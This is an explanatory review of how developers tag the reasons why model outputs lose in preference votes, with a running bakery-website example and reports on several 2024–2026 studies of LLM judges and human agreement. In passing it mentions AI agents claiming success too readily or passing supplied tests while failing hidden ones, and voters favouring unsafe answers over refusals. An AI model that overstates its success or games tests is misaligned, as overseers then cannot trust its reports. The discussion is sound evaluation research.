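The method needs adjusting for lost comparisons, because it assumes that every output has something wrong with it. In early experiments, Chirkova and colleagues found that LLMs invented issues in correct outputs, and that GPT-4o tended to list three issues for any output when allowed to list several. To compare two models, they suggest analysing the outputs of both and keeping separate counts. A developer could use the method on a sample of winning and losing outputs to draft a list of failure types, and then have people merge, define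 and test them.

### Testing a list

A developer should first check that each definition describes something a judge can observe. "A button does nothing when clicked" meets this test if the judge has a click log. "Generic template-like layout" is harder to judge, because two careful people could look at the same page and disagree. Freitag and colleagues defined "awkward" style only as having "stylistic problems". One of their six English–German translators used this category more than usual, and another barely used it. A developer can make such a category clearer by adding examples, or accept that it records an opinion.

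Failure categories can overlap even when their definitions are clear. In one VideoVIBE example, a user enters 33,332 in a money-transfer form and the confirmation page shows $500,000. The correct answer is "non-functional interactive control", although the form does respond and "state carryover failure" seems to describe the problem better. In another example, a user types an engraving for a product and the order summary shows "undefined". The correct answer is a failure to carry information between steps. The same kind of fault gets different labels because each question covers only one dimension.

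A boundary rule would settle such cases, for example by reserving "non-functional" for controls that don't respond at all. Freitag and colleagues used a more general rule. If a stretch of text had several errors, translators marked the most severe one, and if the errors were equally severe, they chose the category that came first in the list. This rule is easy to follow, but it gives extra errors to the categories near the top, which can distort the reported share of each type.

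A list needs an "other" tag for faults it doesn't cover, as well as the "none" option. In another VideoVIBE example, a budgeting site counts the same bill in two categories. GLM-4.6V found nothing wrong but had to choose a tag, so it chose "language requirement violation" while noting that the whole site was in English. A "none" option would have avoided the false tag, though the judge would still have missed the double counting.

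If judges use "other" often, the developer should read those cases and consider adding tags. In Freitag and colleagues' data, "other" accounted for 0.5% of errors in English–German translations and 0.1% in Chinese–English ones, which suggests that the main categories were broad enough. After a pilot, they also added a category for text too garbled to separate into individual errors. The equivalent for a website might be a page that doesn't load.

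The right level of detail depends on what the developer will do with the results. Separate tags are useful when two faults need different repairs. VideoVIBE has only one failure mode for motion quality, covering missing animations and problems with direction, speed and timing, although motion quality accounts for 16.3% of the benchmark's questions. Runtime stability and rendering availability together have six failure modes but account for only 7.7%. A developer working on animation would need to divide the motion tag further, while someone with a small sample might have to combine some of the rarer tags.

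Severity belongs in a separate field. Otherwise the list soon fills with variants of each tag, such as "slightly low contrast" and "very low contrast". Two levels may be enough. Many versions of MQM have a "critical" level above "major", but Freitag and colleagues dropped it because they expected raters to disagree about the difference. Severity should describe a fault's effect on the user's task, not on the vote. An order button that doesn't work is a serious fault in a bakery site even if the voter never clicks it.

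Finally, the list must describe differences as well as defects. The slide-deck project's tags include "text overflow", which is a fault, and "logical clarity", which is a strength. If a losing deck is tagged "logical clarity", the tag could mean that the deck was clear or that it wasn't. It is safer to give each tag a neutral or negative name and record separately which output is worse. Some tags make sense only as comparisons. For example, a photograph on one site may be good but still less appealing than the one on the other site.

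### Five tags for the bakery sites

A short list for the bakery comparison might look like this:

| Tag | When to use it | Boundary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | Text is hard to read on its background | Includes the labels on buttons |
| Dead button | A button does nothing when clicked | If the button does something else, use "wrong result" |
| Wrong result | A button opens the wrong page or loses what the user entered | Do not use it for a message that correctly rejects an invalid order |
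| Less appealing photographs | One site's photographs make the food look less attractive than the other site's do | Comparison only; if a photograph fails to load, use "other" |
| Other | No other tag covers the fault or difference | Describe it in a few words |

The judge marks each of the first three as present, absent or unclear on both sites. A fault is major if it prevents a customer from reading essential information or placing an order, and minor otherwise. For photographs, the judge marks only which site is worse, if either. As in the earlier prompts, it can also answer "none" or "unclear".

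On the losing site, the pale text and the broken order button are both major faults. The judge can now also record that the site's photographs are less appealing. Like the pale text, this could explain the vote to the developer even if the voter never clicked anything. If the "Order now" label is also pale, the button gets two tags, because darkening the label wouldn't make the button work.

Suppose someone then clicks the order button on the winning site and it opens a page about the bakery's history. The losing site has a "dead button" and the winning site has a "wrong result". Compared tag by tag, each site looks worse on one tag, but customers can't order from either. The developer can fix this by borrowing MQM's hierarchy and putting both tags under a broader one, "button does not work". The judge then compares the sites on the broader tag and rates them equally bad, and the developer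 can still use the specific tags to see what to repair on each site.

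## What large sets of votes reveal about losing outputs

The five bakery tags describe faults that might make a site lose votes, but the list doesn't show which ones do. With thousands of votes, a developer can look for differences that recur across many pairs and check which of them correlate with losing, instead of asking a judge why each output lost. Voters don't have to give reasons. So far, researchers have mostly tried this on text.

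### Proposing differences and testing them

Two projects from 2024 worked out the basic procedure, which is to propose differences, have a model mark which output shows each one, and test whether the marks predict the votes. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) shows an LLM a pair of answers and the vote, and asks for rules that would explain the vote, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. An LLM then applies each rule to the pairs, marking either the answer the rule favours or the rule as not relevant. The program keeps the rules that best match the votes, provided they are relevant to at least 10% of the pairs.

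This procedure proposes rules with the votes visible but tests them with the votes hidden. A rule invented to justify one known result is unlikely to match the votes on hundreds of other pairs. To check that the rules came from the votes, Findeis and colleagues reversed every vote in a set of 648 pairs. An LLM without rules agreed with 34% of the reversed votes. When given rules derived from half of the pairs, it agreed with 61% of the reversed votes on the other half.

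*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) first uses an LLM to read answers from two models and propose scales on which they differ, such as formal to friendly. This step doesn't use the votes. Two LLM judges then mark which answer is further along each scale. Each judge does this twice with the answers in opposite orders, and a mark that changes with the order counts as a tie. VibeCheck drops any scale on which the judges' kappa is below 0.2.

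On conversations from Arena, the remaining scales correctly predicted which model wrote which answer 80% of the time, but predicted the vote only 61% of the time. A difference that makes two models easy to tell apart may therefore have little to do with which one people prefer.

Both methods depend on which differences an LLM detects. Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings with a human-compiled list of differences between ChatGPT's answers and human ones. VibeCheck found most of them but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts.

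### Common traits and costly traits

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, use a fixed list of 40 traits instead. For each pair, an LLM judge marks which answer shows a trait more, or that the trait doesn't separate them. Two numbers follow from these marks. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picks one answer. Kappa measures how well those picks agree with the votes, and is negative if the answer with more of the trait usually loses. Multiplying them gives the trait's strength:

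strength = kappa × relevance

Because the answers appear in random order, chance agreement is 50% and kappa converts directly into a win rate. Two traits from a sample of 10,000 Arena conversations show why both numbers matter.

| Trait | Relevance | Kappa | Win rate of the answer with more of it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 0.07 | −0.75 | about 13% | −0.05 |
| Is more verbose | 0.96 | 0.16 | 58% | 0.16 |

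A refusal nearly always loses, but few pairs contain one, whereas length makes a small difference in almost every pair. A developer who wants to raise a model's leaderboard rank would look at strength, while one who wants to know how a refusal affects the vote would look at kappa.

The same trait can also help in one task and hurt in another. Verbosity had a strength of 0.20 for songwriting and 0.16 for CVs and cover letters, but −0.03 for professional emails. The tag "too short" might therefore explain why a song lost but mislead the developer about why an email lost.

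One of the researchers checked the judge by labelling 100 pairs for ten traits without seeing the judge's labels. The two sets of labels agreed 78% of the time on whether a trait was relevant. When both labelled a trait relevant, they agreed 86% of the time on which answer showed it more. Random labelling would give about 50% agreement on each measure.

For the trait "more factually correct", however, the second figure was only 61%. This weakens one of the study's more encouraging results, that Arena voters favour factually correct answers (a strength of 0.11). The judge also tended to label answers as more correct when it rated them as longer, better structured and more confident, so some of the apparent preference for correctness may be a preference for those qualities.

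### Learning the differences without a list

A fixed list can reveal only the traits on it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, first released in October 2025, have a program learn the differences from the answers themselves. The method has five steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program subtracts answer B's numbers from answer A's.
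2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to reconstruct these differences from just 32 features. It uses about four for any one pair. A feature is positive if A shows more of something, negative if B does, and zero if the feature plays no part in that pair.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values for a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis".
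4. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, receives the description and 300 new pairs. It marks which answer fits the description better: +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. The correlation between these marks and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. Movva and colleagues drop a feature if this correlation isn't statistically significant.
5. A logistic regression tests whether each remaining feature predicts the votes.

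The votes play no part until the last step, which uses this formula:

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, both measured in standard deviations. σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. The regression estimates α, β and γ from the votes, and β is the one of interest. Including ℓ prevents the regression from attributing the effect of length to a feature that is common in long answers.

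An increase of one standard deviation in z multiplies A's odds of winning by e^β. In Community Alignment, a collection of votes on value-related conversations, writing in prose instead of a list had an average β of −0.37. An increase of one standard deviation therefore multiplies the odds by e^(−0.37) ≈ 0.69, which lowers an even chance of winning to about 41%.

Movva and colleagues also report each effect as a change in win rate, with length held constant:

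| Collection of votes | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF, on helpfulness and harmlessness | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

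Arena's voters voted against refusals, while the people who judged HH-RLHF's answers preferred refusals when the request was violent or illegal. A developer therefore can't safely assume that the reasons outputs lose in one collection apply to another.

The figure of −31 points compares pairs in which A shows more of the feature with pairs in which B does. Because the order is random, this means the refusing answer wins roughly 35% of the time and its rival 65%, not that the refusing answer's win rate falls from 50% to 19%.

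That is still a much milder effect than the 13% win rate in Feedback Forensics. The samples differ, and only Movva and colleagues adjust for length. The feature may also cover more than its name suggests, since it occurs in 16% of Arena's pairs, whereas an LLM judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones in a collection of votes. A measurable preference concerns a feature that varies between the paired outputs, whether or not anyone cares about it. An expressed preference concerns a feature that also predicts the votes. If every bakery site in a collection has a working order button, for example, no number of votes can show whether people mind a broken one.

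What votes can show depends on how the outputs were produced. Community Alignment and another collection, PRISM, gave people the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to discuss the topic. Community Alignment's came from one model, prompted to write four answers with diverse values, and differed more in content. PRISM's votes can therefore show how people react to an evasive answer, while Community Alignment's are better for showing what kind of advice people like.

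When a failure tag doesn't predict losses, voters may not mind the fault, or both outputs may have it in nearly every pair, like the flicker in the video example. Before concluding that a fault is harmless, a developer should count the pairs in which only one output has it.

### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues evaluated predictions of votes with AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Across five collections, the human-readable features averaged 0.672. A reward model, a language model trained directly to predict votes, averaged 0.766. The features therefore captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

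Scores varied widely around the average. The features scored 0.700 on Arena's votes, close to the reward model's 0.716, but only 0.587 on HH-RLHF, where the reward model scored 0.789. Even on Arena, the features leave a lot unexplained, because the reward model they nearly match often fails to predict the vote.

Movva and colleagues also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness may dominate those votes and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. A developer of coding tools would therefore still need tags for bugs.

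A more direct test used explanations that some Community Alignment voters had written, which the method never sees. GPT-5 checked 5,000 pairs for a match between a voter's explanation and any of the four most active features. The explanation matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features, so the features pick up some of what voters say mattered to them. The inactive features probably matched that often because some descriptions are broad. The roughly 40% of explanations that matched no active feature don't necessarily mean that the features were wrong, because people's accounts of their own choices are also unreliable.

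In one mismatch, a voter chose a plot outline for a 20-minute film because it was the most structured answer. The most active feature was a focus on time management, presumably because the outline gave a length in minutes for each part. The feature described the answer correctly but had little to do with the voter's stated reason.

The descriptions are a weak point of the method. Their average fidelity was 0.33, and about 20 of the 32 features in each collection passed the test. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, so a passing description can still miss much of what its feature responds to. Movva and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values.

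The researchers followed this advice with the puzzling result about sustainability. Answers that emphasised the topic did badly in Community Alignment, although 75% of the voters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. "Irrelevant content" would therefore be a better failure tag than "mentions sustainability", which could lead a developer to remove the subject even from answers where it belongs.

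Reading the pairs with the largest refusal values also showed that the losing answers had correctly refused toxic requests, while the winning answers were often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the 1,000 most extreme pairs and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its performance on other tests didn't suffer. A "refused" tag can therefore predict a loss very well even when the developer should keep the refusal.

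Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five collections, taking 50 features from each method. Of their own features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of votes, compared with 28 of the older method's. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce general rules about creativity, clarity or directness, and it missed Arena voters' preferences for formatted answers and for unsafe ones. But 21 of its features remained significant when the researchers put both sets into the same regression, so the general rules still added some predictive information.

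### Votes on clinical answers

Arena's voters are anonymous visitors, and experts might vote more carefully. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,804 votes by more than 700 clinicians on medical answers from 13 models. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, where a negative score meant a clinically meaningful failure.

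The model that ranked first by votes failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings. The model in second place failed in 7.2%. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the models didn't all answer the same questions. Better evidence comes from about 5,200 comparisons in which the same clinician voted and rated both answers:

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Rated equal | Chosen answer rated lower |
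|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. The table supports a somewhat narrower claim. Clinicians rarely chose an answer they considered more harmful, but in about two-fifths of votes they saw no difference in harmlessness, so something else must have decided those votes. A judge that tagged every losing answer "less safe" would contradict the clinicians' harmlessness ratings 46% of the time.

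To find out what else mattered, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict the votes from different groups of features. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features don't help and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness gave 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness, which the paper calls surface features, gave 0.588. Whether an answer refused or told the user to seek care made almost no difference. All the features together gave 0.731.

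The first two scores add up to far more than 0.731, so the groups overlap. Answers that clinicians rated as safer also tended to be clearer or more complete, and the regression can't show which of these qualities led clinicians to vote for an answer. Calling completeness a surface feature is also debatable in medicine, where an incomplete answer may leave out a warning sign. And because the voters supplied the ratings, a clinician who liked an answer overall may have rated it generously on everything.

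### From a pattern to a single vote

A fault can cause losses in a dataset without explaining most of the losses in which it appears. Suppose that 1,000 comparisons each pair a bakery site that has a dead order button with one that doesn't, and that the sites with the dead button lose 600. Suppose also that the sites are otherwise equally good, so the same sites would have lost 500 with working buttons. If a dead button never helps a site, it changed the result in only 100 comparisons, and the other 500 losses would have happened anyway. A judge that gave "dead button" as the reason for all 600 losses would be wrong about 500 of them, and the totals don't show which 100 it got right.

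The same calculation works for the Arena figures in Feedback Forensics. Answers that refused the request lost about 87 times in 100. If they would otherwise have lost 50 times in 100, the refusal changed the result in 37 of those 87, or about 43%. The less verbose answer lost 58 times in 100, so on the same assumption its brevity changed the result in 8 of those 58, or about 14%.

Even these estimates are doubtful, because real outputs usually differ in other ways too. A regression can help, but it adjusts only for the differences it includes. Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis et al.) acknowledges that several different sets of rules may explain the same votes equally well. Establishing the cause requires an experiment, such as repairing the button, leaving the rest of the site unchanged and collecting new votes.

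An average preference can also be wrong for an individual voter. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the voters preferred paragraphs. If one of them rejected an answer written in paragraphs, the most obvious explanation based on the dataset would be the paragraphs, even though that voter preferred them.

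*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tries to infer individual preferences from a few choices. In its example, a student chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student did so because they wanted small classes, not because Brown comes first in the alphabet. A standard preference model doesn't encode this common sense, so it treats both differences as equally plausible reasons.

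Their method gets that common sense from an LLM. For each of many sample pairs, the LLM writes reasons for choosing each option, so knowing the result can't influence them. An LLM then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth and action intensity for films. The preference model may use only these dimensions to explain a person's choices.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, each of whom made 20 choices. A model using the named dimensions predicted held-out choices more accurately than one using the same number of random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

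Some participants also saw what the model inferred from each choice and could keep or remove each inference. This raised accuracy by another 4.5 points for dilemmas. It made no reliable difference for films, but people still preferred the resulting descriptions of their taste. A voter may therefore approve a judge's explanation that sounds right but doesn't help predict their choices.

It isn't clear how well the method would work on the outputs that Arena's visitors compare. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied it to LLM answers, the named dimensions captured 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas. They didn't test the LLM answers with people.

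### Weighing the bakery tags

A developer with many votes on websites could fit the regression to the blind tags from the earlier prompt, with controls suited to websites, such as the number of pages. For each tag, z would be 1 if only site A has the fault, −1 if only site B has it, and 0 if both or neither do. The developer would leave out the pairs that the judge marked "unclear".

Suppose low-contrast text strongly predicts losses and dead buttons barely predict them. Low-contrast text is then the better guess about why the bakery site lost. The weak result for dead buttons is still a poor reason to leave the button broken, because it could just mean that few voters click on anything before voting.

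## Do judges and people assign the same failure tag?

The regression on the bakery tags assumes that the judge tagged the sites correctly. If the judge often reports dead buttons on sites whose buttons work, "dead button" may be only weakly linked to losing because the tags are wrong, not because voters don't mind dead buttons. To check, a developer can have people tag the same outputs and compare their tags with the judge's.

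*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) examines whether judges and people agree on a tag that describes a mistake in mathematical reasoning. Beesetty originally wanted to measure how often different models made this mistake. It appeared to be the most common failure in all twelve models, but this result depended largely on the order in which a program checked the categories.

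### Twelve models, eleven languages and four categories

The twelve models attempted 22 school maths problems in eleven languages. The problems used eight basic structures with different numbers. After removing failed runs, Beesetty had 2,316 answers, of which 1,546 were wrong.

An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, received each question, the correct answer and the transcript of the model's working. It decided whether the model's answer was right and looked for evidence of three kinds of failure. For each kind, it quoted the relevant text or wrote "none". A fourth category covered everything else.

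| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Compositional Collapse | The model notices a necessary part of the problem, then drops or misapplies it |
| Reasoning Drift | The early steps are correct, but a later step introduces an error that spreads |
| Format Instability | The answer breaks a required format (checked for one set of problems only) |
| Mismodeling | The judge found no evidence for the other three |

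The judge could find evidence for several categories in one transcript, but Beesetty wanted a single label for each wrong answer. A program therefore checked the categories in a fixed order, starting with Collapse, and used the first one with evidence as the label.

The first two definitions, Collapse and Drift, overlap. Suppose a bakery bakes 60 loaves, sells 40 and gives away 5, and the question is how many are left. A model lists all three numbers, correctly calculates 60 − 40 = 20, and gives 20 as its final answer. It listed the five loaves but left them out of the calculation, which is Collapse. Its early steps were also correct and a later one was wrong, which could count as Drift.

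The judge found evidence for more than one category in 50.1% of the wrong answers, and nearly all of these cases combined Collapse with Drift.

### How the order of the tests changes the result

Ten invented bakery sites show why this matters. All ten lost their comparisons, and a program gives each one a single label.

| Number of sites | Low-contrast text? | Dead button? | Label if text comes first | Label if buttons come first |
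|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | No | Low-contrast text | Low-contrast text |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Low-contrast text | Dead button |
| 2 | No | Yes | Dead button | Dead button |

For the same sites and the same findings from the judge, low contrast accounts for eight of the ten losses if the program checks text first, while dead buttons account for seven if it checks buttons first.

Beesetty's data had a similar structure. About 26% of the wrong answers had evidence only for Collapse, 15% only for Drift, and 49% for both. Collapse therefore accounted for 76.4% of failures when the program checked it first and 26.4% when it checked it last. Collapse was the most common category under three of the six orders that could make a difference, and Drift was the most common under the other three.

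Swapping the order of Collapse and Drift changed the most common failure category for eleven of the twelve models. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 50.0% of failures were labeled Collapse under the original order, and 77.4% were labeled Drift after the swap. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5, for which only 10.9% of failures had evidence for more than one category. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so Beesetty couldn't tell whether its mistakes were easier to classify or it treated its own work differently.

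Overlap was more common among weak models, affecting 62.6% of failures in the four models with less than 10% accuracy and 38.7% in the other eight. The order of the tests can therefore distort one model's results more than another's, which makes comparisons between models especially risky.

Failure tags can depend on the labelling method even without an LLM judge. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) used fixed rules to classify the failures of small models that had to call weather tools in response to mostly Polish requests. Reversing the order of the rules would have changed the labels of 101 of one model's 140 failures (72%).

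In another of Prejzner's models, a single defect triggered two tags. The model put a tool's name in the wrong field, so the program rejected the request as malformed. Because the tool never ran, the program also recorded a fault in the sequence of tool calls. The rules checked for malformed requests first, so the final label happened to match the cause.

Keeping every tag avoids the problem, so Beesetty could report that 76.4% of wrong answers had evidence for Collapse and 64.7% had evidence for Drift, whatever the order. These figures add up to more than 100% because many answers count towards both. They are still only as accurate as the judge's evidence, which Beesetty then checked with people.

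### Agreement on the answer but not the category

One native speaker for each of the eleven languages took part, and together they reviewed 179 transcripts. They saw the same question, correct answer and working as the judge, though some of the longer transcripts had been shortened. They didn't see the judge's findings or the name of the category. Beesetty asked them to mark each final answer right or wrong and, for the wrong ones, to say whether the model had identified an important detail but later ignored or misused it.

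The judge and the reviewers agreed about correctness in 97.8% of cases, for a kappa of 0.932. They mostly disagreed about Collapse. The reviewers considered 142 answers wrong, and the two sets of labels for these answers were as follows:

| | Reviewer: Collapse | Reviewer: not Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: not Collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

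They agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 answers, or 50.7%. Chance alone would have produced 45.7%, so kappa is only 0.093.

A result this low could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or that people can apply it consistently but the judge applied it differently. To find out which, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers without seeing the earlier labels. The second reviewers marked 21 answers "Unclear". On the other 121, the two rounds of reviewers agreed 83.5% of the time (kappa 0.659). Neither round's kappa with the judge was above 0.1.

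The category was therefore usable, at least for people who had the same short definition and example. Leaving out the 21 unclear answers somewhat overstates agreement, but kappa between the two rounds is still 0.467 if every "Unclear" counts as "yes".

A second LLM judge would have been a poor substitute for the second round of human reviewers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the judge's original prompt, had a kappa of 0.333 with Claude Sonnet 5 but less than 0.1 with either round of reviewers. Comparing only the two judges would have shown modest agreement without revealing how little either agreed with the reviewers.

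### The same model with the human instructions

Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the reviewers' instructions word for word and had it label the 142 answers again. Both rounds of reviewers had given 121 of those answers a definite label. The model marked 15 of the 121 "Unclear", which leaves 106 for comparison.

| Raters | Answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First and second reviewers | 121 | 0.659 |
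| Judge with original prompt, and second reviewers | 121 | 0.094 |
| Judge with original prompt, and second reviewers | 106 | 0.147 |
| Judge with human instructions, and second reviewers | 106 | 0.636 |
| Judge with human instructions, and first reviewers | 106 | 0.537 |
| Judge with human instructions, and judge with original prompt | 106 | 0.197 |

With the new instructions, the model agreed with the second reviewers almost as well as the first reviewers did. It agreed much less with its own earlier labels. Dropping the 15 unclear answers explains only a small part of the improvement, since dropping them raised the original judge's kappa only from 0.094 to 0.147.

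Beesetty identifies four differences between the original prompt and the human instructions:

- The judge's definition covered details that the model had "noticed or invented", while the reviewers' definition covered only details it had noticed.
- The judge had to look for evidence of every kind of failure in every transcript. The reviewers answered one yes-or-no question, and only about answers they considered wrong.
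- The reviewers had an example to follow, and the judge didn't.
- The prompt told the judge to assess the working against the supplied correct answer.

The human instructions also allowed "Unclear", which the original prompt did not. Beesetty changed all of this at once, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered most, but it does show that a low kappa alone is not enough reason to replace the model or abandon the tag. The developer should first check that the judge and the people are answering the same question.

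The second difference is a particular concern for failure tagging because asking a judge to look for every tag encourages it to find something. The blind bakery prompt also has the judge check every tag, but it allows the answers "absent" and "unclear".

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that clearer instructions can help both people and models. The three researchers and 13 language models classified political texts using identical instructions. When judging whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers at first agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters) of about 0.27. Alpha rose to 0.64 after they added clearer definitions and rules for borderline cases.

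Most of the recent models also agreed more with the researchers after the change, and several scored between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models did worse, perhaps because the instructions had become more complicated. The texts contained topics and rhetoric rather than failures, but the result supports Beesetty's finding that instructions can matter as much as the choice of model.

Nakamura and colleagues also found that models disagreed most on the texts that divided people. A developer can therefore run several judges, read the cases where they disagree, and use those cases to improve the definitions. This won't reveal mistakes that all the judges share, so people still need to check some of the cases where the judges agree.

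### Two translations with a missing detail

Comparing the judge with native speakers also revealed a fault in the maths problems. The original judge reported Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers, and much of the excess came from one pair of problems.

In the English version, Ibrahim has dogs with "13 puppies with spots" each, and the question asks what percentage of all the puppies have spots. The correct answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations omit "with spots" for Ibrahim's puppies, so a model given only the translation should answer 99 out of 900, or 11%. All twelve models scored zero on these translations.

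The judge reported Collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese cases, while the two rounds of human review reported it in 4 and 8. The judge had the reference answer of 89% and often concluded that a model had noticed Ibrahim's puppies and then misused them. One second-round reviewer wrote that the model had counted the puppies as unspotted because the text didn't mention spots.

Beesetty had already used a program to compare the numbers in each translation, and it had found other errors, including a missing count of vacant flats. The program couldn't find this one because the number 13 was still there. A similar problem could arise with websites if the request in the judge's prompt differed from the one the models received. The judge would then mark the websites down for not following instructions that the models were never given.

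With this set of problems excluded in all languages, the judge reported Collapse only 1.17 times as often as the reviewers, in 56.5% of wrong answers compared with 48.2%, but kappa rose only to 0.180. The judge and the reviewers were often labelling different answers, so similar totals are weak evidence that individual tags are correct.

The study is small, and its agreement figures could change with other reviewers or problems. Each language had one reviewer per round (Beesetty was the first for Telugu), so an unusual result for a language could come from a strict reviewer. The sample deliberately included many answers that the judge had flagged, so its rates don't apply to the full set.

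A more basic limitation is that both rounds of reviewers, and the judge in the rerun, saw the same example, in which a model calculated a quantity and then left it out of the last step. This example may have led all of them to apply the same narrow version of the category. The kappas of 0.659 and 0.636 therefore show that people and a judge can apply this definition consistently when given this example. A different example might have produced different labels.

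### Which categories hold up

High agreement among people doesn't guarantee that LLM judges will agree. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu, 2026) studied models compressed by storing their numbers less precisely. Two people labelled 300 of the models' answers using six categories and reached a kappa of 0.906. On a separate sample of 600 answers, two passes by LLM judges agreed 71.3% of the time, but agreement varied greatly by category.

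| Category | Meaning | Kappa between people | Agreement between judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Failure | Correct answer with sound, complete reasoning | 0.852 | 90.3% |
| Hollow Convergence | Correct answer, but steps are missing or impossible to check | 0.723 | 82.2% |
| Shortcut Collapse | Wrong answer after skipping necessary steps | 1.000 | 80.6% |
| Premise Hijacking | Wrong answer based on a false assumption | 1.000 | 38.8% |
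| Overcounting | The model reaches the right result, then keeps calculating | 1.000 | 7.7% |
| Confidence Snowballing | One early error spreads through otherwise correct reasoning | 1.000 | 0% |

In the table, the people disagreed only about whether a correct answer showed enough working, while the judges disagreed mainly about wrong answers. Oladri and colleagues had expected both groups to have trouble with the same categories. Percentages and kappas aren't directly comparable, and there were only 36 cases of Confidence Snowballing and 13 of Overcounting. Even so, a judge's label for Confidence Snowballing is clearly unreliable if a second pass never confirms it.

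This weakens one of the study's main results. In the smallest model, heavy compression appeared to raise Shortcut Collapse from 44% to 78% of wrong answers and lower Confidence Snowballing from 15.8% to 0.2%. Oladri and colleagues consider the rise more reliable than the fall because the judges agreed much better about Shortcut Collapse. But the judge gives each wrong answer only one label, so it could have raised the share of Shortcut Collapse by applying that label to cases of Confidence Snowballing.

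The study doesn't report how often the judge agreed with the people, so the human kappa of 0.906 doesn't show whether they assign the same tags. Some of the study's published examples also look wrong. One correctly says that a car travelling at 60 miles per hour for 2.5 hours covers 150 miles, but the table marks this as a wrong answer caused by Shortcut Collapse. The example of Confidence Snowballing also reaches the right total.

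*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM judges with people. Its categories describe what each sentence does in a model's reasoning, such as applying a known formula, so they aren't failure tags. Kappa between judges and people was 0.880 on whether a final answer was correct. Agreement was only 0.45 to 0.52 on tasks such as deciding whether a sentence fitted a category, measured by kappa or correlation depending on the task.

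On well-defined categories, the same measures rose to 0.800 and 0.918. This supports using clear definitions, but Venhoff and colleagues don't explain how they decided which categories were well defined. If they chose those categories after seeing where people and judges agreed, some improvement was inevitable.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) gives the most useful evidence about specific failure tags. Two panels of three people examined 182 failed attempts by AI agents at tasks such as programming and answering questions. The judge later used the same kind of definitions and could assign up to three tags. The researchers first dropped six of their 18 tags because the two panels didn't agree well enough on them. For six of the remaining 12, agreement between the judge and the people reached a kappa of at least 0.5.

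The six tags that passed were for a wrong factual answer, a specific bug, code that wouldn't parse, a missing file or other result, an obstacle in the computing environment, and work that passed the supplied tests but failed hidden ones. For most of these, the judge can point to something definite, such as an error message or a missing file. The tags that failed included those for claiming success too readily, skipping a check, and changing the wrong part of a program. These often require the judge to decide what the agent should have done.

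The average kappa for the six successful tags was 0.61, compared with 0.71 between the two panels. The researchers' conclusion that the judge matched human quality on these tags is too generous. They revised the definitions over 14 rounds using the same 182 cases they used to measure the final agreement, and they averaged only the tags that passed. Agreement would probably be lower on new cases.

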